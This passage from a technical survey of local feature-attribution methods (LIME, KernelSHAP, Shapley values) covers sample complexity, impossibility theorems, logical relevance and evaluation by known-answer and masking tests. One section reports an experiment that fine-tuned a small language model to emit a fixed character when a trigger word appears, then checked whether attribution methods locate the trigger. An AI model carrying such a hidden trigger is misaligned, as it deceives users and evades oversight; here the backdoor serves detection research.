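| C-Shapley | 0.380 | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.105 |
| GradCAM | 0.318 | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.089 |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that LEG and LEG-TV consistently do better than other methods. They are clearly better when the masking shifts intensities, but KernelSHAP is clearly better when it uses the mean colour. With black masking, the difference between LEG-TV and KernelSHAP is smaller than the standard error of 0.004. The results probably reflect the methods' different targets, since shifting intensities resembles the noise used in LEG, while painting regions in one colour is closer to the removals used in KernelSHAP.

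Any improvement of LEG-TV over plain LEG is also within the standard errors, so the linear program's benefit in this test is a map that is easier to read. In a separate check on 30 images, the researchers replaced VGG-19's parameters with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output. LEG-TV's maps gradually lost their pattern, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned.

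### Query counts and error bars since 2025

Recent theory gives much smaller query counts for Shapley values than for narrow-kernel LIME. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* shows that, for bounded outputs and n features, about n log⁴ n queries are enough to control KernelSHAP's error beyond its leading term. For LeverageSHAP, which draws masks by a different rule, n log² n are enough. With 20 features, and ignoring constants, these are about 1,600 and 180 queries, compared with over a million possible masks.

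*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that KernelSHAP's estimates are approximately normally distributed around their limit when there are many samples, and gives their covariance, so an analyst can report a standard error for each feature's estimate. The paper checks the result on a nonlinear function of four features, where the 14 masks besides the empty and full ones are enough to compute the exact values.

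Choosing the perturbations more carefully can also reduce sampling noise. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, present EAGLE, which fits a Bayesian linear surrogate and tracks the uncertainty in its weights. At each step, it queries the nearby perturbations expected to reduce that uncertainty most. With d features, the total information after t queries is at most of order d log t, so each query tends to add less than the one before. They prove that the number of queries needed grows only linearly with d.

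The proof assumes that the black box is linear apart from random noise, so there is no approximation error. For a black box like Model 1, if EAGLE queries some masks more often than others and the fit does not correct for this, the weights converge to a different value. The reported uncertainty would still shrink towards zero around that value.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* allows for approximation error. It defines a relevance error over the inputs where the surrogate gives the same output as at the explained input. This error is the average squared difference between the black box's outputs on those inputs and its original prediction, divided by 4. If the surrogate uses k features and matches the original prediction exactly, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−c))ᵏ times the fidelity error, where c measures how closely the perturbations cluster around the input. With five features,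 this factor is 32 for uniform sampling (c = 0) and 1.9 for c = 2. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with k and only logarithmically with the total number of features, provided that a solver finds the true optimum. For the paper's faster approximate algorithm, the number also grows like e^(2c), so local explanations are again the difficult case.

In the experiments, LIME had a consistently higher relevance error than these exactly matched surrogates, whatever the number of samples. LIME doesn't require its surrogates to match the prediction, and using more samples doesn't change that.

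### Errors that a rerun will not reveal

Standard errors and reruns with new seeds measure sampling noise, so they can make estimates look reliable even when the quantity being estimated was badly chosen. Sarpong and Commey point out that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on how the analyst fills in missing features. By default, it fills them in as if they were independent of the features it keeps. A perturbed loan applicant might then be 22 years old with 30 years of employment. With enough queries, the standard errors would be tiny, but the Shapley values would still depend partly on the black box's outputs for such impossible applicants.

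Tan and colleagues measured how much LIME's explanations depend on the baseline by explaining the same photographs with six baselines (black, white, red, blue, yellow and each superpixel's average colour) and comparing the highest-ranked superpixels. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average Jaccard index for the top superpixel stayed below 0.7. For single items the index is either 1 or 0, so the top superpixel changed in over 30% of comparisons. Rerunning LIME with new seeds but the same baseline would not detect this dependence.

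## What is proved about the limits of additive weights

Additive weights have limits that no choice of loss, solver or constraint removes. Two of these limits can be proved in a few lines.

### Models that agree on the samples

A query-based method uses only the perturbations, the black box's output on each, and the sample weights. If two black boxes give the same output on every perturbation, the method solves the same optimisation problem for both and, with the same random seed, returns the same additive weights. No choice of loss or constraints can distinguish the two black boxes, because the loss and constraints apply only to this data. The black boxes may differ in any way on other inputs.

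Random sampling limits how often two black boxes can disagree on the masks without being detected. If they disagree on 0.1% of the masks, 5,000 random masks have about a 0.7% chance of missing every disagreement. But the masks set each feature only to its original value or its baseline. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses sine functions to show what this can hide. Suppose the black box outputs sin(wx) for a single number x, and the baseline is 0. If wx is a nonzero multiple of 2π, the output is 0 both at x and at the baseline, so the weight is 0. Even querying every mask does not reveal that the output swings between −1 and 1 in between.

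### Different models with equal weights

The other short argument applies even when the analyst has queried all the masks and the features have only two values. A black box with two features might output 0 when neither is present, a when only one is present and 1 when both are. Adding either feature then raises the output by a if the other is missing and by 1 − a if it is present. Least squares with equal sample weights and the Shapley value both average these two effects, so each feature gets a weight of (a + 1 − a)/2 = 1/2 whatever the value of a. But removing one feature from the full input lowers the output by 1 − a.

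| Black box | Outputs for neither, one, both | Weights | Loss when one feature is removed from the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (needs both features) | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Additive model | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Either feature is enough | 0, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |

Changing the loss does not help as long as the method gives interchangeable features equal weights and makes the weights add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. If there are only two features, they are interchangeable, and this difference is 1, each weight must be 1/2.

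LIME does not require that sum, and the narrow kernel that gave Model 1 weights of 0.91 separates the three models. With this kernel, both weights are 0.50 for the additive model and 0.09 for the last one. But it separates them by almost excluding the input with neither feature from the fit.

Fidelity, measured by R² with equal sample weights, is 1 for the additive model and 0.67 for the other two. A reader could therefore tell from a published R² that something is missing, but not whether both features are needed or either one is enough.

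The problem grows quickly with the number of features. With ten features, a black box has 1,024 outputs on the masks, and an additive surrogate has 11 coefficients. Under least squares, the outputs can change in 1,013 independent ways without changing any coefficient.

### Which way should the customer move?

Suppose a refused customer wants to know whether a higher income would raise her score, and that the score depends on income alone. It is 0.6 at her income of €50,000 and 0.2 at the baseline of €20,000, so the weight of income is 0.4. The score could be rising at €50,000, or it could have peaked at €45,000 and be falling. In both cases the weight is the same and the surrogate fits perfectly on the masks.

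Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this ambiguity is general. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its weights add up to the prediction minus the model's average output over the baseline distribution.
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the weight it would get from its own function alone.

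SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem fixes an input x, a feature j and an interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. It assumes that the baseline distribution gives some probability to values of the feature just outside the interval. It also assumes that, for each local behaviour under test, the class of possible models contains every model that follows this behaviour inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition when the local behaviour is piecewise linear.

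Now take any two behaviours on the interval, such as "rising" and "falling", and any test that chooses between them using only the method's weights. The test's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that it correctly accepts the first. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that it correctly chooses the second. The theorem states that

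specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip, with a specificity and sensitivity of 1/2, already reaches this limit.

The proof extends the income example. If a model depends only on feature j, linearity and completeness make that feature's weight equal to the output at xⱼ minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function outside the interval can move that average to any value without affecting the behaviour inside, so any weight is compatible with any local behaviour.

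### How often does this happen?

The theorem concerns the worst case, because the test must work for every model in the class. A bank's actual model may be much better behaved than the models in the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. They conclude that the weight and the slope there have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. This condition is not enough, although the result does hold if the baseline also has a mean of zero. For example, with n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.75, the signs disagree in only about 2.5% of cases. That baseline is close to the input, so the difference between the outputs at the two points is a good guide to the slope.

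They trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For each feature, they used each method to predict whether raising or lowering it by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and two gradient methods did much better on some of the tables but not others, and every method was close to guessing on the images. The image tests used single pixels as features, which are harder to judge than whole regions.

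Bilodeau and colleagues used a version of LIME that adds normal noise to the input instead of masking features. The successes of this version therefore do not carry over to the masked version, which would give the customer above the same weight as SHAP, 0.4.

### Asking the model directly

Querying the model at €51,000 and €55,000 is a simpler way to answer the customer's question. Once somebody has stated a question, they can often test it without computing weights.

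Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for one such test, which checks whether the output responds to a feature at all. They assume that the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. The test compares models that don't respond anywhere within a distance δ with models whose output moves by at least ε somewhere in that range. With n random queries, it never raises a false alarm, and it detects a response with probability

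1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. Three evenly spaced queries, at one third, two thirds and the whole of the distance, detect every such response. This is because no point in the range is more than 0.0083 from a query or from the original input, and a change of 0.01 cannot disappear within that distance.

Testing features jointly is much harder. In the paper, detecting over 90% of responses takes about 20,000 queries for ten pixels that may change together, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray.

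These guarantees depend on L, which an outsider may not know. A decision tree has no finite L, since its output jumps. Without a finite L, the argument about agreement on samples applies to direct queries too, because the model's output could take any value between two queried points. A direct query at €51,000 would still give the customer her exact score there, which a surrogate cannot guarantee.

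*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* similarly concludes that a function's gradient at one input is not informative if the function could be any polynomial, because some polynomial has that gradient and also passes through any finite list of other points. The gradient is informative if the possible functions have bounded gradients that change smoothly. Suppose the slope in some direction is s and changes by at most β per unit. A step of length λ then raises the output by at least sλ − βλ²/2, which is positive for every λ below 2s/β. If the customer's score initially rises by 0.02 per €1,000 of pay and β is 0.001, any pay rise under €40,000 is certain to raise the score.

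### No surrogate is best everywhere

Han and colleagues show that LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and five other methods all minimise the expected loss between the black box and a linear surrogate over a neighbourhood, meaning a distribution of perturbed inputs. The methods differ only in their neighbourhoods and losses.

Their "no free lunch" theorem uses d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any surrogate in the class G can reach for the black box f. Even if a surrogate in G has loss at most ε throughout the neighbourhood used to fit it, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(f, G). This follows from the definition, because the surrogate's worst loss over all inputs is at least d(f, G), and any neighbourhood containing the input with that loss has the stated property.

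For additive surrogates and squared error, d is 1/16 for Model 1, because the smallest possible worst-case error is 1/4. For Model 2, d is 0, so the theorem sets no limit.

The theorem shows only that each surrogate is poor somewhere, but the paper concludes that no method can be best on every neighbourhood. Two of the tied absolute-error fits to Model 1 support this stronger claim. The fit with weights of 1 and 1 is the only exact fit on the three masks that keep at least one feature, and the fit with weights of 0 and 0 is the only exact fit on the three masks that drop at least one, so no surrogate is best on both neighbourhoods.

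The same pattern appeared when Han and colleagues tested methods on a network that predicts life expectancy. When they replaced features with zero, the methods based on masks and those that scale the input towards zero were best at identifying unimportant features. When they added small amounts of noise, the methods based on noise were best. A user should therefore choose the neighbourhood according to whether they want to know what would happen if a fact were missing from the application or if it were slightly different.

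*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features across many models. It assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that several models fit the data about equally well but rank two correlated features in opposite orders. A ranking faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, so it is not stable. A stable ranking either is wrong for some of the models or leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. This matters more to a researcher who wants to learn from the data which feature is more important, since retraining could reverse the answer, than to a customer who needs an explanation of the one model that refused her.

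### Relevance as a logical property

Another line of criticism starts from features that guarantee a prediction, like the quiz and exam marks that guaranteed a student's A. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

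Shapley values can contradict this definition with only two features. The example below is from *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), with the outputs rescaled so that they can be probabilities.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

For the input with both features, the first feature guarantees the output of 0.7, so the second is irrelevant. The value of a coalition is the average output over all inputs that share its features' values, with all inputs equally likely. Adding the first feature to the empty coalition raises this average from 0.6 to 0.7, while adding it after the second lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.7. These effects cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the second's is 0.1. If the input with neither feature is used as a fixed baseline instead,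 the Shapley values are 0.2 for the first feature and 0.4 for the second, so the irrelevant feature still ranks higher.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for every n ≥ 4, there is a classifier with n yes/no features, and an input, for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. They also prove that for every odd n ≥ 3, there is such a classifier and an input for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero. In both proofs, they assume that all inputs are equally likely.

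These theorems prove that such classifiers exist but don't show how common they are. The paper shows that at least 249 of the 65,536 possible classifiers with four features give an irrelevant feature a non-zero value. With five features, the lower bound is 65,528 of about 4.3 billion, a far smaller share. The true numbers may be much higher, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes such cases as rather frequent among classifiers with yes/no features. It adds that tools that approximate Shapley values are not guaranteed to avoid the same misleading rankings.

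### What the logical definition leaves out

In one of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in magnitude. Their classifier outputs 1 if the fourth feature is present and exactly two of the first three are. For the input with all four features, the output is 0. The presence of the first three features guarantees this output, and no smaller set does, so the fourth is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while each of the others has a value of −0.12.

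The fourth feature's positive value, 0.17, correctly indicates that the feature favours an output of 1, so it is a mistake to read it as the main reason for the 0. Suppose this input describes a person who wants a 1. She can get it by dropping one of the first three features, provided that she keeps the fourth. Huang and Marques-Silva are right that she never needs to change the fourth feature, but calling it irrelevant hides her need to keep it.

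The logical definition can also be too strict. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others each have a weight of 1, and the output is positive if the total reaches 1,250. When all the features are present, guaranteeing the output requires fixing the first feature and any 250 of the others, so every feature is relevant. But fixing the first feature alone gives the same output for more than 99.9999% of the ways to fill in the rest, so a sensible explanation would mention only that feature.

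When a classifier is itself linear, its weights do show which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) find a smallest such set by sorting the features by how much the score would drop if each took its worst value. In their example, a classifier predicts that a radio listener is young, with a margin of 2.56. The drops for the four stations are 6.43, 5.90, 2.49 and 0. Giving the last two stations their worst values lowers the score by 2.49, which leaves the margin positive, so the first two guarantee the prediction. Applying the same method to a surrogate's weights would give a set that guarantees only the surrogate's prediction.

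### A repair that keeps Shapley values

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé blame the misleading scores on how SHAP assigns a value to each coalition of features, not on the Shapley formula. They propose giving a coalition the value 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score 0. In the two-feature table above, the scores become 1 and 0. In the classifier with 1,000 features, the first feature scores 0.75 and each of the others scores about 0.00025. These scores are more useful than calling all the features relevant.

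The two short arguments still apply to the repair. The new scores treat interchangeable features alike and add up to 1, so Model 1 and the model for which either feature is enough still both get 1/2 and 1/2. To make the computation practical, the new tool counts a set of features as a guarantee if no sampled input with the same values for those features has a different prediction. It therefore cannot distinguish models that agree on the sample. With many features and few samples, a small set may pass because no sampled input shares its values.

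On several tables and on images of handwritten digits, Marques-Silva and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the new scores and SHAP's, even though both tools used the same samples. This shows that, in practice, scores depend heavily on the question they are designed to answer. The result is not independent evidence that the new scores are better, because SHAP was not designed to measure logical guarantees.

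### Adding products of features

The no-free-lunch theorem sets no limit when the black box belongs to the surrogate's class, since d(f, G) is then 0. One response is therefore to enlarge the class with products of features, called interaction terms, as PolySHAP does. With two features, the surrogate becomes b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₁₂z₁z₂. It reproduces all three models with equal weights exactly, and its coefficients distinguish them:

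| Black box | w₁ | w₂ | w₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A product of two mask entries is another column of zeros and ones, so adding these products keeps the least-squares fits and linear programs convex, but it leaves more terms to estimate and read. The last column of the next table gives the best R² for a black box that outputs 1 only if three particular features are all present, with all masks weighted equally.

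| Terms allowed | Coefficients with 10 features | With 20 features | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 11 | 21 | 0.43 |
| Up to pairs | 56 | 211 | 0.86 |
| Up to triples | 176 | 1,351 | 1 |
| All products | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Adding weights for pairs of features recovers much of what single weights miss here, but it doesn't help with some black boxes. For example, if the output is 1 when an odd number of ten features is present, every surrogate without the ten-way product has an R² of 0. The contextual distractors in the six-feature game also need a six-way product, because their harm depends on all six features. An analyst can use the lasso to keep only a few products, but must then query enough masks to tell the candidates apart.

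Interaction terms also change how to read the single weights. In Model 1, both single weights are now 0, although removing either feature from the full input lowers the output by 1. To find that drop, the reader has to add the feature's weight to the coefficients of all the products that contain it. Each mask entry still compares only two values. A product term for income and savings describes how an income of €50,000 or the baseline of €20,000 combines with savings, but the customer cannot learn from it what would happen at €51,000.

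## Experiments with known answers and with masking

The theorems on additive weights prove that certain errors are possible, but don't show how often they occur with ordinary classifiers. Researchers investigate this with two kinds of experiment. In a known-answer test, such as the one with red markers planted in pictures of dogs and cats, they treat a classifier they already understand as a black box and check whether the weights agree with what it does. In a masking test, such as the VGG16 experiment with the largest harmless change, they remove features in order of weight and record how the output changes. Known-answer tests can prove an explanation wrong, but only when the classifier is simple enough, or the planted feature strong enough, for the right answer to be clear. Masking tests work on any classifier, but they measure its response to damaged inputs.

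### Recovering the words a classifier uses

The 2016 LIME paper included a known-answer test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, using 1,600 reviews of each product for training and 400 for testing. They limited each classifier to at most ten words for any one review. They then used LIME to select ten words per review, based on 15,000 perturbations. Its recall of the words the classifiers used was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews.

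Recall ignores false positives. If a decision tree used three words, a list of ten that includes them has perfect recall despite seven wrong entries. Recall also ignores the signs and sizes of the weights. A recall figure from one experiment does not carry over to other data and settings, even for the same type of classifier. In the S-LIME experiments, for example, LIME found only about half of the features that a logistic regression used.

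Ribeiro and colleagues also planted features by adding ten artificial words to the training and validation reviews, each appearing in 20% of one class and 10% of the other. In the test reviews, each word was equally common in both classes, so a classifier that relied on it did well in validation and badly in testing. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user distrusted every planted word that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. It picked the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with those of a greedy method that removes one word at a time. The explanations therefore did reveal the planted words, but the simulated user had the advantage over a real reader of knowing in advance which words were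 artificial.

### Networks built by hand

A benchmark can go further and specify the correct weights. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and worked out from the design what weight each feature should get. The table gives the mean squared difference between those weights and the ones each method produced. The scales differ between rows, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

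| Behaviour of the network | KernelSHAP | LIME, no penalty | LIME with lasso | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.470 | 0.179 | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Output is true only if all features are | 0.355 | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.010 |

All the methods do well when the network is additive and make errors when it isn't. The lasso penalty slightly reduces accuracy on the weighted sum but halves LIME's error when features cancel. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so KernelSHAP's much larger errors in the last row probably come from too few samples.

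The experiments also tested the methods on features that make no difference. In another of the networks, some features add the same amount to every class's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. KernelSHAP and LIME gave these features weights of zero. In a trained version of the network, the average squared weight was at most 0.007. On the same network, DeepLIFT, a method that uses the model's internals, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that a widely used software library applied one of DeepLIFT's steps in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. A masking test would have given a poor score without showing that the code was at fault.

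### Knowing the model is not knowing the weights

The benchmark's "right" weights are open to dispute whenever the network is not additive. Model 1, for example, fits two of the benchmark's designs, which give its features different weights. The first design is a network that outputs true only if all its features are true. Lee and colleagues divide the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip, so each feature of Model 1 would get ½. The second design is a network in which one feature changes another's weight, as the second feature of Model 1 changes the first one's weight from 0 to 1. For such networks, the benchmark removes the first feature from the complete input and credits it with the whole drop in output, which is 1. It then removes the second feature, which no longer changes anything, and gives it 0.

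The row on cancellation has a similar problem. Suppose a feature would add 3 to the output, but a second feature cancels it. The benchmark's answers are 3 and −3, while the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −1.5, because in half of the orders the cancelling feature comes first and neither feature changes the output. Some of the errors in that row, including the 0.055 for Shapley sampling, therefore come from different definitions of a weight. When the model is known, we can still be sure which features it uses and, if it is additive, how much each one contributes.

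### From simple models to realistic ones

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not hold for real ones, and their test on a language model suggests that the difference can be large. They trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to reply with one fixed Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". One version otherwise behaved like the original. The other was trained so heavily on the trigger that its score on a set of school maths problems fell from about 50% to 8%. They then measured how much of the positive credit each method gave to the trigger word.

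| Method | Version that otherwise works normally | Version trained harder |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece of text at a time | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Every method found the trigger far more easily in the model that could do little else. The surrogates are not the only cause of the low scores in the middle column, because even removing the trigger, which measures its effect directly, assigned it only 8% of the total attribution. Either many other words also affect how likely the model is to give the fixed reply, or the score is a poor measure of what the method found. In both cases, the test is wrong to treat the planted word as the complete answer.

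Another way to make the test realistic is to explain a transparent model that people might use. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an explainable boosting machine on a health survey of 442,067 people to detect who had had a heart attack. This kind of model adds up one curve per feature, plus some terms for pairs of features, so anyone can read off how important each feature is. The trained model performed about as well as the best black boxes in the study (an AUC of 0.843, against 0.844).

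The researchers then ran KernelSHAP and LIME without access to the model's structure and compared their feature rankings with the exact ranking. KernelSHAP ordered 86% of feature pairs correctly with 25 explanation samples and about 94% with 500. LIME stayed at about 81% regardless of the number of samples. (The paper reports Kendall's τ, converted here to percentages.) LIME's top ten features and the true top ten had a Jaccard index of 0.45, which means they shared about six features.

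LIME's result stayed the same as samples were added, so it seems to have converged to a different ranking, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that it never converged. LIME's default weight for a column such as body mass compares values inside one bin with values outside it, whereas the exact importances describe the feature's effect across the whole survey. More samples cannot remove that difference. The test also averages importance over many people, so it doesn't show how often LIME was wrong about a single person.

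### Insertion and deletion curves

For most black boxes nobody knows the right answer, so researchers test explanations by masking features, usually with insertion and deletion curves. For insertion, the analyst starts from the baseline, restores the features from the highest weight to the lowest and records the output after each step. For deletion, she starts from the complete input and removes the features in the same order. The score is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average of the recorded outputs. A good explanation should have a high insertion score, because restoring the important features first quickly raises the output, and a low deletion score, because removing them first quickly lowers it.

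Suppose a classifier has three features, A, B and C, and outputs 0.1 when all three are missing. A and B together add 0.5, but neither adds anything without the other, and C always adds 0.3. With all three present, the output is 0.9. A and B are interchangeable, so three of the six possible orders of the features cover every case.

| Order of weights | Outputs as features return | Insertion score | Outputs as features go | Deletion score | Difference |
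|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| A, C, B | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| A, B, C | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The two scores give different best orders. The best order for insertion starts with C, since restoring A alone has no effect. The best order for deletion starts with A, since removing A from the complete input lowers the classifier's output by 0.5, while removing C lowers it by only 0.3. No single order can express both facts about the classifier. A common way to combine the scores is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. The best order is then C, A, B, which is also the order of the Shapley values (0.3, 0.25 and 0.25).

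These scores depend only on the order of the weights, so weights of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.25 score the same as weights of 100, 1 and 1. This can hide real changes in an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped people's ages into bins without changing the classifier. KernelSHAP's weight for age changed by more than its usual variation between runs in all six conditions, and LIME's did so in two. The rankings of the features barely changed, and the top three stayed the same, so a masking test would have given nearly the same score before and after. Patel also shows that KernelSHAP's weights changed because binning is equivalent to explaining the same model at a rounded input with rounded background data.

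### What takes the place of a removed feature

In the three-feature example, suppose C is the applicant's income and the analyst has been replacing it with zero. She now replaces it with the average income, which is close to the applicant's own, so C adds only 0.05. The output with all three features missing rises to 0.35, and the complete input still scores 0.9. For the same classifier and applicant, the best insertion score is now 0.70, for the order A, B, C, while C, A, B still scores 0.57.

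Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) measured this effect on ConvNeXt, an image network, in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They compared their own method with RISE, which scores pixels by averaging the network's outputs over many random masks. The numbers are insertion scores minus deletion scores.

| Replacement for masked pixels | Their method | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
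| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blurred image | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The ranking of the three methods is the same in every row, but the lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 to 0.063. In the masking test of LEG, however, the leading method changed with how the researchers masked the pixels.

The baseline inside the explanation method matters as well. *VARSHAP* (2025) ranked methods on tests of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, where 1 is the best rank. KernelSHAP's average rank was 3.74 when it filled in missing features with values drawn from the data and 4.86 when it used zeros. LIME's variants ranged from 5.51 to 5.81. Changing the baseline therefore shifted KernelSHAP's average rank by 1.12, more than the 0.65 between its zero version and the best LIME variant.

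Masked inputs may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives the example of the restaurant review "poor drinks, decent food, great service", which masking can turn into "UNK drinks decent UNK UNK service", where UNK is a placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues instead replace each removed word with a random word of the same part of speech and, where possible, the opposite sentiment, so "great" might become "awful". This makes the text more natural, but the drop in the score then measures the effect of adding "awful" as well as the effect of removing "great".

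A classifier can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones. When it does, a surrogate fitted to the perturbed inputs misdescribes how the classifier treats real cases.

### Training an explanation to score well

If a better curve means a better explanation, one can search for the ranking with the best curve. Møller and colleagues do this by training a second network to rank the pixels of any image given to a fixed classifier. For each training image they draw a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels and replace the rest with zeros, noise or a blur. They then adjust the second network to raise the classifier's probability for the class it predicted from the original image. This uses the classifier's gradients, so the method needs more than query access to the classifier.

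Because k is random, a few values can represent the whole curve. By the paper's bound, for an image of 50,176 pixels, about 730 random points are enough to estimate the area to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Training uses only six points per image and relies on averaging over many images.

Their theory assumes what they call monotonicity, meaning that the best set of k features is always part of the best set of k + 1. One ranking then gives the best set of every size, and maximising the area finds that ranking. Additive classifiers meet this condition because their best set of k features is always the k that contribute most. The three-feature classifier violates it, since its best single feature is C, with an output of 0.4, but its best pair is A and B, with 0.6. The order with the highest insertion score is C, A, B, so its top pair is C and A, whose output is only 0.4. Møller and colleagues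 accept that monotonicity is unrealistic for many real models, and point out that the method still runs without it but loses its guarantee.

They trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. The scores are again insertion minus deletion.

| Classifier | Trained ranking | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt, an earlier trained method) |
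| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Only one of the three leads, on ConvNeXt, was significant at the paper's level of 0.001. The method took 12 to 16 minutes to train for each classifier and then produced explanations about 3,000 times faster than RISE.

A score is less informative when a method has been trained on it. Most of the rival methods did not optimise these curves, so the comparison partly shows the benefit of doing so. The score also depends on the quality of the training. RISE found much better rankings for VGG16 by the same measure, so the trained method's 0.395 reflects the second network more than VGG16.

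Some evidence suggests that the method learned more than the quirks of the test. The test photographs were new, and a version trained only with random noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, although the scoring used zeros and blurring. Training favours pixels that preserve the prediction when kept, but the ranking also did well when the researchers removed pixels until the predicted class changed. On ResNet50 they had to remove 17% of the image, compared with 24% for RISE.

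All of these checks still use masked images. Scattered pixels on a blurred background might keep the probability high because the classifier reacts oddly to that image, rather than because it relies on those pixels in the original. Training through the classifier's gradients is an effective way to find pixels that cause such reactions. Møller and colleagues report no test with a known answer. Planting a marker in the classifier's training data and checking whether the trained ranking puts it near the top would help to distinguish these two explanations.

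### When a feature is used but not needed

For an additive classifier, the same explanation scores best on both kinds of test. It ranks the features by their true contributions, which gives the highest insertion score and the lowest deletion score, and it gives zero weight to features that the classifier ignores.

The tests can give conflicting results when features duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.1, plus 0.6 if A or B is present, plus 0.2 if C is present, and ignores D. The best insertion score comes from restoring A and then C, which brings the output to 0.9. B and D can follow in either order without changing the score, so the insertion test doesn't distinguish B from D. A recovery test would count B as used. The best deletion score comes from removing A and B first, because the output stays high until both are gone.

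The LIME paper compares LIME with a greedy method that removes the words with the largest effect until the prediction changes, much as a deletion test does. On decision trees, the greedy method recovered far fewer of the words that the classifier used than LIME did, because removing a single word often had no effect. Single removals did better on the language model trained hard on "Bumfuzzle". One word decided the reply, and removing pieces of text one at a time attributed the reply entirely to that word, while LIME gave it about a third of the attribution. Single removals therefore work well when one feature is decisive but badly when several can substitute for each other, and an analyst with a real black box seldom knows which case applies.

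### Does a close fit find the right features?

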